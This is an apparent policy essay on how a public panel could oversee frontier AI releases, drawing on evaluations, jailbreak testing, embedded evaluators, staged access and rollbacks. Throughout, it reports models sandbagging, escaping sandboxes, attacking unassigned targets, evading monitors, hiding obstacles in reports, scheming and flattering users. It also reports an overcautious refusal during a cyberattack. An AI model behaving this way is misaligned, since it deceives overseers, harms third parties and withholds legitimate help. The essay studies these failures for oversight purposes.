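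Competent testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that some results had improved and others had worsened, and two experts judged the new model weak at devising threats. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's published results, Zvi suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also have measured different skills. The cybersecurity results are easier to reconcile. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, and the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which was already very strong.

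There is sharper disagreement about how much Anthropic's models speed up its own research. In November METR estimated that AI was accelerating research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk, and Zvi objected strongly. METR's estimate refers to another internal model of roughly similar ability, so the two assessments do not cover quite the same thing. A panel asked to approve Mythos 5.2 would have had to decide whom to believe, and it might reasonably have worried more about the internal model, which was not up for approval.

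### Whether the safeguards hold

A capable model may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers with separate filters called classifiers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Testers then try to bypass these safeguards. A prompt or technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, or a universal jailbreak if it works across many kinds of request.

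AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

Tests of safeguards are better at exposing weaknesses than at ruling them out. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. A million similar attempts by real users could still include up to 1,000 successes. Real attackers are likely to succeed more often than this calculation suggests, because they share what works and can keep trying for months.

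Developers also tighten and loosen safeguards late. OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 handles high-risk requests after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and Zvi reports that this only partly solved the problem. Anthropic reported about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said that the safeguards were just as robust, according to Help Net Security. The filters could be blocking fewer harmless requests from biologists, or missing more dangerous ones. To tell which, a panel would need the share of harmful requests that got through each version.

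This evidence matters more now that crossing a capability threshold doesn't stop a release. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It released the model with stronger safeguards and reduced refusals only for a small, separately approved group. Anyone who approves such a model is relying on its safeguards to work.

### How the model behaves

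Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, while behaviour tests check for things it does unasked, such as deceiving its user, ignoring limits or tampering with its own monitoring. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

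In a full simulation run by AISI with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported these figures at the end of September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. A panel deciding on the release would have needed them beforehand.

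OpenAI also tests a new model's behaviour by simulating deployment, having it answer in conversations that users had with an earlier model. In a version of this test that used coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 per cent of cases, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. Transformer notes that this rate was far higher than GPT-5.5's. At that rate, a million such tasks would produce about 2,500 of these actions.

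OpenAI says it predicted the risk of most attack techniques with high accuracy by replaying past user conversations, according to Digital Today. The one estimate that was off by a factor of ten or more involved GPT-5.4 and a trick called "Calculator Hacking". But the method can only replay what users have already asked. A new model may attract different requests, and the old conversations won't show any abilities its predecessor lacked.

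Behaviour tests have already stopped a release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authorisation. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI decided by itself to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

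### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a frontier model can often detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Models pick up on artificial details, such as a password left conveniently in view or an unusually neat moral dilemma, and some note in their written reasoning, before answering, that the scenario may be a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

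Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it recognises a test and breaks them 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will record violations in 0.5 per cent of cases, a tenth of the real rate. Digital Today reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests 99.72 per cent of the time. At that recognition rate, this hypothetical model would break the rules about once in 7,000 tests, but once in every 20 tasks for users. Simulated deployment sharply lowered the recognition rate because it uses conversations from real users.

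The problem has grown with newer models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to Zvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated and did not always show it in its written reasoning.

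It can also be hard to tell whether safety training has worked. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers taught two models to read and reason about rules against scheming (appearing aligned while pursuing other aims). Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that part of the fall might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's falling rates of sandbox escape.

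Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch this, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Anthropic tries to compensate for the weakness of its tests by monitoring training, reviewing records of internal use, bringing in outside testers and studying the computations inside the model.

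Because of evaluation awareness, a panel should usually take a bad result more seriously than a good one. A model that attacks the wrong target in a test will do so under some conditions, while a model that behaves well may only have noticed the test. But a model may also attack because it infers that it is in a simulation and nobody would be hurt. AISI's 29.2 per cent could therefore be too high or too low as a forecast of real behaviour, although the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol would still be a reason to ask what changed.

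### How long outside testers get

Most of the evidence above comes from developers, who choose what to test and what to publish. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

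Outside evaluators often have little time. METR raised concerns about how little time it had to test o3 and o4-mini, and said that testing capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage risk. Evaluators may also receive a different model from the one the public gets. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested before release was stronger at AI research than the released one.

Investigators had similar trouble after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI gave two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit two days on site, later extended to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

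A longer review found more. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions and a possible way for coding agents to bypass security limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. Nobody could have found these flaws by questioning the model from outside, because they were in the company's own systems.

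METR has also tried separating such reviews from releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the review periodically. A review on a fixed schedule can cover models that the company never releases.

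### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to placing independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. UA.News' *Anthropic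 grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the arrangements whose length or staffing the organisations have announced.

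| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, three weeks in July and August | Monitoring of agents | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October | Models, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may describe |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Covert behaviour in training, tests and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, and Apollo may explain the effect |
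| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | No results on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired said that the terms make it easy to hide things, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, which said it dismissed them for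 improperly sharing information with outside collaborators.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

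As Zvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission matters because California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested the claim yet, but a panel deciding on OpenAI's next release would want to know how many of those incidents the evaluators had heard about.

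None of the evaluators at either company can stop a release. They could still give a panel independent evidence, especially if the public body running the panel hired them and they reported directly to the panel.

### The system card

The public learns about most of these tests from the system card, which the developer publishes with a new model. It describes the capability tests, the thresholds the model has reached, the safeguards, known misbehaviour and the results of outside tests. A card can include unfavourable findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra disclosed that the model was better able to evade monitoring.

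The developer still decides which tests to include and how to describe them, and it writes the card while or after deciding to release. A panel would need an earlier draft, with time to ask questions and get further tests done before launch. The draft would also have to describe the final safeguards, or the panel would be in the same position as AISI with GPT-5.5.

Model cards are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor than for establishing that either is safe. If each release is a small step beyond the last, a panel could approve every one and later find that the total change was larger than it would have accepted at the start. Zvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's biology tests, where scores rise a little with each model and nobody can say in advance which rise will matter.

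### What has to stay secret

Some of the evidence cannot be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Tests also lose their value if they become public, because later models may train on the questions. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to competitors. In the July and August pilot, the researchers used devices that never left OpenAI's premises.

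Not all of these reasons justify keeping evidence from a panel. A panel would seldom need the exact wording of a jailbreak, since it could decide based on how long experts took to find one and whether they could find another after the fix. But it may need to see commercial secrets to judge the developer's claims. Members could read them under a duty of confidentiality, but they could not then explain their full reasons in public. A company whose release was delayed would press for those reasons, and so would people who thought the panel had approved something dangerous.

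After that pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's terms are better for a public decision because OpenAI may not remove a finding simply for being unfavourable, and if it removes confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Under these terms, a panel would at least know which conclusions it was taking on trust.

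## What does widening access show that testing cannot?

Tests before release can only imitate users. A developer that releases a model in stages learns what people do with it, what they try to make it do, and what effects result. A panel could review this record before deciding whether to approve each new stage. Each stage adds only some users or some abilities, so a mistaken approval should do less harm than it would at first release.

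Some of this evidence could hardly come from a test. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were overly cautious and refused, so Hugging Face had to turn to an open-source Chinese model. A tester can count refusals in advance, but only an emergency shows their consequences. Similarly, the first organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview found security flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them, a limit of the software industry that examining the model would not have revealed.

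### Anthropic's steps with Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave the model to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

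Anthropic based this decision on its own tests. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that holding the model back may have been a responsible choice. She objects that one private firm decided alone, with no public deliberation and nobody to hold it to account.

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security. One source also said the extra users would take up computing power the government needed for its own use of the model, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, so people outside the original 50 or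 so organisations may have been able to use it. The government was judging the risk while competing for the same computing power, a conflict of interest that a citizens' panel would not have had.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, going further than the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had worked with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding. As evidence, it reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It gives no comparable figure for misuse or security incidents among the partners, and a panel would have needed both figures.

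Anthropic also wrote that a general release would have to wait for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that it knew of no developer that had built them. Within ten days, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, a version of the model that blocks cybersecurity work that could be used offensively. Anthropic had settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it concedes that many users found them too broad. Access to the earlier model's capabilities in other fields went from some 200 organisations to a mass market in a single step.

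The government then forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and decided how they came back. Mythos 5 returned first, to a group of government-approved organisations, and the restrictions on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). When the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the department.

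In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 by letting business customers have it scan their own code. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not talk to the model, so they could not ask it for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly.

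In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out a standing procedure with three tiers of access. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, is open to individuals who prove their identity. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, covers up to 75 people per organisation and requires evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The company aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. It can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

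Anthropic's reviewers look at who the applicant is, what work it does and how well it protects its accounts. They don't review, for each application, how the model has behaved with its existing users. A panel could leave applications to staff and decide when a tier should open, how many people it should admit and which models it should include.

### OpenAI's steps with GPT-5.6 and Astra

In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. About 20 companies took part. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". No official had published criteria for choosing the customers.

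OpenAI divided its cybersecurity customers into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters for approved defenders, although the model itself still refuses many requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent in its ordinary version and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0 per cent. Moving a customer from Blue to Red therefore changes the help it can get with this kind of work far more than admitting it to Blue does.

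When Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September, the company added an even narrower stage of access. It gave the full cyber features to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and declined to name the testers. According to Forlini, OpenAI would open these features to Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", which it did not define numerically.

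The public evidence for the decision came from OpenAI's own tests, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added that the first safeguards would probably obstruct more legitimate work than it ultimately intended. It was therefore planning to loosen them before it had seen how users would respond.

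The general version of Astra spread much faster. It went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and "over the coming days" to everyone on a ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plan, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*). OpenAI had taken a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It has since added monitoring, but a release stage that lasts a few days can still end before anyone notices what went wrong.

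In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. On the same day it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole Red tier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. A panel reviewing the older model's record would already have faced a request about its successor, which OpenAI rates one level more dangerous.

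### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model has completed n uses without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, and each use is independent of the others, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no events in n trials is the one that gives such a record a 5 per cent probability. That rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

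By this rule, 3,000 clean uses put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 1,000, the same as the 3,000 failed jailbreak attempts in the previous section. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses would still have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. For a model that fails once in a million uses, the chance would be 99.7 per cent, so the record is almost no evidence about failures that rare. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes three million clean uses, which would take 50 organisations 300 days if each gave the model 200 tasks a day. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about half that time.

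The rule also implies that a "small step" must be small relative to the previous stage. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a stage with k times as many uses could bring up to about 3k failures on average, whatever the value of n. A stage four times as large as the last could bring 12 failures, and one a thousand times as large could bring 3,000. A panel that could tolerate a dozen leaked passwords might accept the fourfold step. If the failure is an attack on a hospital network, the evidence for even the fourfold step is very weak.

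Real uses are also far from independent. If 20 companies each use a model 150 times, and whether it fails depends mostly on each company's set-up, the 3,000 uses are closer to 20 trials. The upper bound on the share of companies with a dangerous set-up is then about 14 per cent.

Early users are unusual too. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to run background checks and control the devices their staff use. These staff are among the people least likely to attack anyone, so their clean record is some evidence of whether the model makes mistakes or breaks rules on its own, but little evidence of what criminals would do with it. The general public will also give the model vaguer instructions and check its work less carefully.

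The formula assumes a fixed rate of misuse, but the rate also changes over time. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks somebody will probably find one. The failure rate could then rise suddenly as attackers share the method, and months of clean use would have given no warning. Developers also adapt. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study new jailbreaks. A panel would learn more from how quickly the company finds and blocks them than from the number of days without an incident.

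### Robotaxis in San Francisco

California already uses staged approval for driverless cars, another technology that operates among the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

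In 2022 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise and its competitor Waymo, a sister company of Google, then asked to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

City officials objected, mainly because the cars had blocked fire engines and ambulances. On 10 August 2023, after hours of public comment, the commission voted 3 to 1 to allow the expansion. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commissioners did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would therefore have to travel about 240 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe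 on that measure, and Cruise's cars had travelled only a few million.

A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software then moved it towards the kerb, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the commission suspended its passenger service, while Waymo kept its permits.

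This history supports approval in stages up to a point. Driving on real streets led to a sequence of events that the August debate had hardly touched on, and the regulators could stop one company 75 days after the vote without stopping the other. But they relied on the company for evidence. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it first showed officials the footage. Cruise disputed this, though in 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators. The flaw was also in software that the whole fleet shared, so any added cars would have had it too. Copies of an AI model share their flaws in the same way.

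A panel supervising AI would find it harder than the commission to detect harm and trace its source. An injured pedestrian is visible at once, and the police know which car was there. But someone who uses a model to write malicious software may not attack for months, and investigators may never find out which model the attacker used.

### What counts as an expansion

The commission could define an expansion by streets, hours, speed and weather. Access to a model can grow in more ways, several of which add no users. The table gives examples from 2026.

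| What grows | Example | What a count of customers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Project Glasswing grew from about 50 to about 200 organisations | How many people in each organisation use the model |
| Looser safeguards | The Daybreak Red model completed 57.3% of advanced requests in the GPT-5.5 version and 95.0% in the GPT-5.6 version | The same customers get much more help |
| Tools and products | In August Anthropic was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products | People could benefit from the model without being its customers |
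| Autonomy | GPT-5.6 was to get an "ultra" mode that splits work among several agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) | One request starts more work, with less human attention to each part |
| Lower price | Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* | The same budget buys about three times as much use |
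| Countries | The June expansion covered more than 15 countries | Some governments could compel a user to hand over access |

Publishing the weights also widens access, but it would be the last expansion a panel could approve, because the developer would then control no further steps.

Organisations apply to Anthropic's verification programme for named models "and future models", so an approval given for Mythos 5.1 can carry over to a more capable model that did not exist when the applicant was reviewed. A panel would have to say whether its own approvals also cover later models.

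If the rule depends on the size of each step, a developer can divide a large step into small ones. Suppose a panel must approve any increase in customers of more than 25 per cent. A company that grows by 20 per cent at a time could go from 50 organisations to more than 5,000 in 26 steps without asking for approval. This need not be a trick, since companies often expand gradually for good reasons. In October, for example, Anthropic's help page listed customer-facing products built on the programme's models as "not open yet". Anthropic later changed the page to invite applications for products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Such a change in wording would look too minor for a panel, yet a series of them could open the programme to a very different public.

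A better rule would measure growth from the level the panel last approved. If the developer had to return to the panel each time access doubled from that level, the same growth from 50 to 5,000 organisations would need seven approvals. A tenfold limit would need two, but by the rule of three, each tenfold step could bring up to about 30 failures even if the previous stage had none.

Counting organisations alone would still not be enough, because different kinds of growth multiply. If a developer doubles its customers, cuts the price to a third and lets each request start four agents, the model could do 24 times as much work. A limit on the total computation customers use would cover all three changes, but not a new tool or a weaker filter. The panel would therefore also need a list of changes that require approval whatever their size. The list might include access to payment systems and any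 cut in the share of dangerous requests the model refuses.

The list has to let developers tighten safeguards immediately, because a company that discovers a jailbreak can't wait a month for the panel to meet. But one update to a filter may block more attacks and also let through more borderline requests. Anthropic writes that it is still refining its safeguards to reduce mistaken blocks. If every such change needed a vote, the panel would have little time for anything else. It could instead set a minimum level of protection, have an outside laboratory test the safeguards regularly, and meet when the result falls below that level.

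None of these rules would cover a model that the developer uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, which played a key role. OpenAI had not released or publicly named the second model, and has since deactivated it. OpenAI writes that the danger of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as external deployment. A panel that decided only on wider access would never have received a request about the second model, because no outside customer had access to it.

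## Which of these decisions can be undone?

A citizens' panel can err by approving a harmful model or by refusing a safe one. The harm depends partly on whether anyone can correct the mistake later. A panel can usually reverse a refusal, though the delay does some harm. An approval becomes harder to reverse as the model moves towards public release, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back.

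### Reversing a refusal

If a panel refuses a training run and later changes its mind, the developer can start the run then. Until then, it has to pay for the chips it had planned to use. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million. (Six weeks is the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November for its own next run.) The real loss would be smaller, because the developer could use the chips to serve customers or run small experiments.

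A panel can later permit training that it first refused, but the developer's lost competitive position is harder to recover. A rival that kept training will have a newer model, and customers who switched to it may not come back. If the rule binds every developer in the country, only foreign competitors can take the lead, but in a close race that may be the loss a government fears most.

Delay also harms the public. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, approving it a year late does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Refusals may discourage companies from planning projects. The economist Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a legal change that might have extended product liability. A panel whose refusals were hard to predict could have a similar effect on AI, and a single later approval would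 not reverse it.

A refusal at release is easier to reverse, since the model already exists and the developer can launch it as soon as the panel agrees. The model is still dangerous in the meantime, because thieves can try to steal the weights from the developer's servers and staff can keep using the model unless the panel has forbidden that too. The panel could remove most of the danger by ordering the developer to delete the model, but reversing the refusal would then mean paying for the whole training run again.

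### Undoing a training run

A panel that has approved a training run could order the developer to stop it or to delete the resulting model. Deletion is technically simple, but it has to cover every backup and every copy saved during training, and it would not remove any smaller models the developer had distilled from the large one. OpenAI deactivated the unnamed model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a company can switch a deactivated model back on as long as it keeps the weights.

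Even after deleting the weights, the developer would keep what the model had already produced, which after months of internal use may include software, better training methods and data for a successor. If the panel feared that the model would speed up research on more dangerous ones, a refusal at release may come too late to prevent that.

Theft is worse because the original weights stay in place, so the developer may not notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it would take a little more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer then deleted the original, the thief would have the only copy. The thief would still need expensive hardware to run the model at scale, so a foreign intelligence service could do more with it than a lone criminal.

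A developer also can't recover the weeks of compute it uses on a training run, though it can resell the chips. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms can't recover most of what they spend on investment, but can often delay investing until they have more information.

Approval becomes easier to justify at each later stage, even if nobody learns anything new, because the money already spent can't be recovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs 3 to train and that its expected benefit after release, minus the expected harm, is 2. Before training, the whole project is worth −1, so a panel should refuse. After training, the 3 is already spent and release is worth 2, so a panel with the same evidence should approve. A developer that expects to face a panel only at release therefore has a reason to train first and ask afterwards.

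People also tend to mistakenly treat money already spent as a reason to continue. Investors and employees who would lose from a refusal will encourage the panel to make this mistake. Voters who had to decide on reactors already built or half-built were in a similar position.

### Withdrawing a release

As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw a model by shutting it down or by sending users to another version. Developers have sometimes done this very quickly, as with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

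According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update reached all users by Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem at once. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier tests had not predicted the problem. OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. A panel with the same results would probably have approved the update.

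The rollback was fast because OpenAI still had the old version ready and every user reached the model through the company's servers. But the rollback could not undo what people had done on the model's advice in the few days before. OpenAI said it could not predict every issue before launch and would rely partly on real use to find subtle changes in tone or style. Relying on real use is reasonable when the harm is mild and spread across many conversations, but it would be a poor policy for a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

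A few months later OpenAI tried and failed to remove GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and withdrew the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no notice period (Willison, 2025). GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

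Some of the protesters relied on GPT-4o for work, and others had grown attached to it. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people had lost models they treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days and found that about 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work or similar tasks, while about 27 per cent described an emotional bond. One user with a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. They do suggest that a fairly small number of committed users can make a company reverse a withdrawal.

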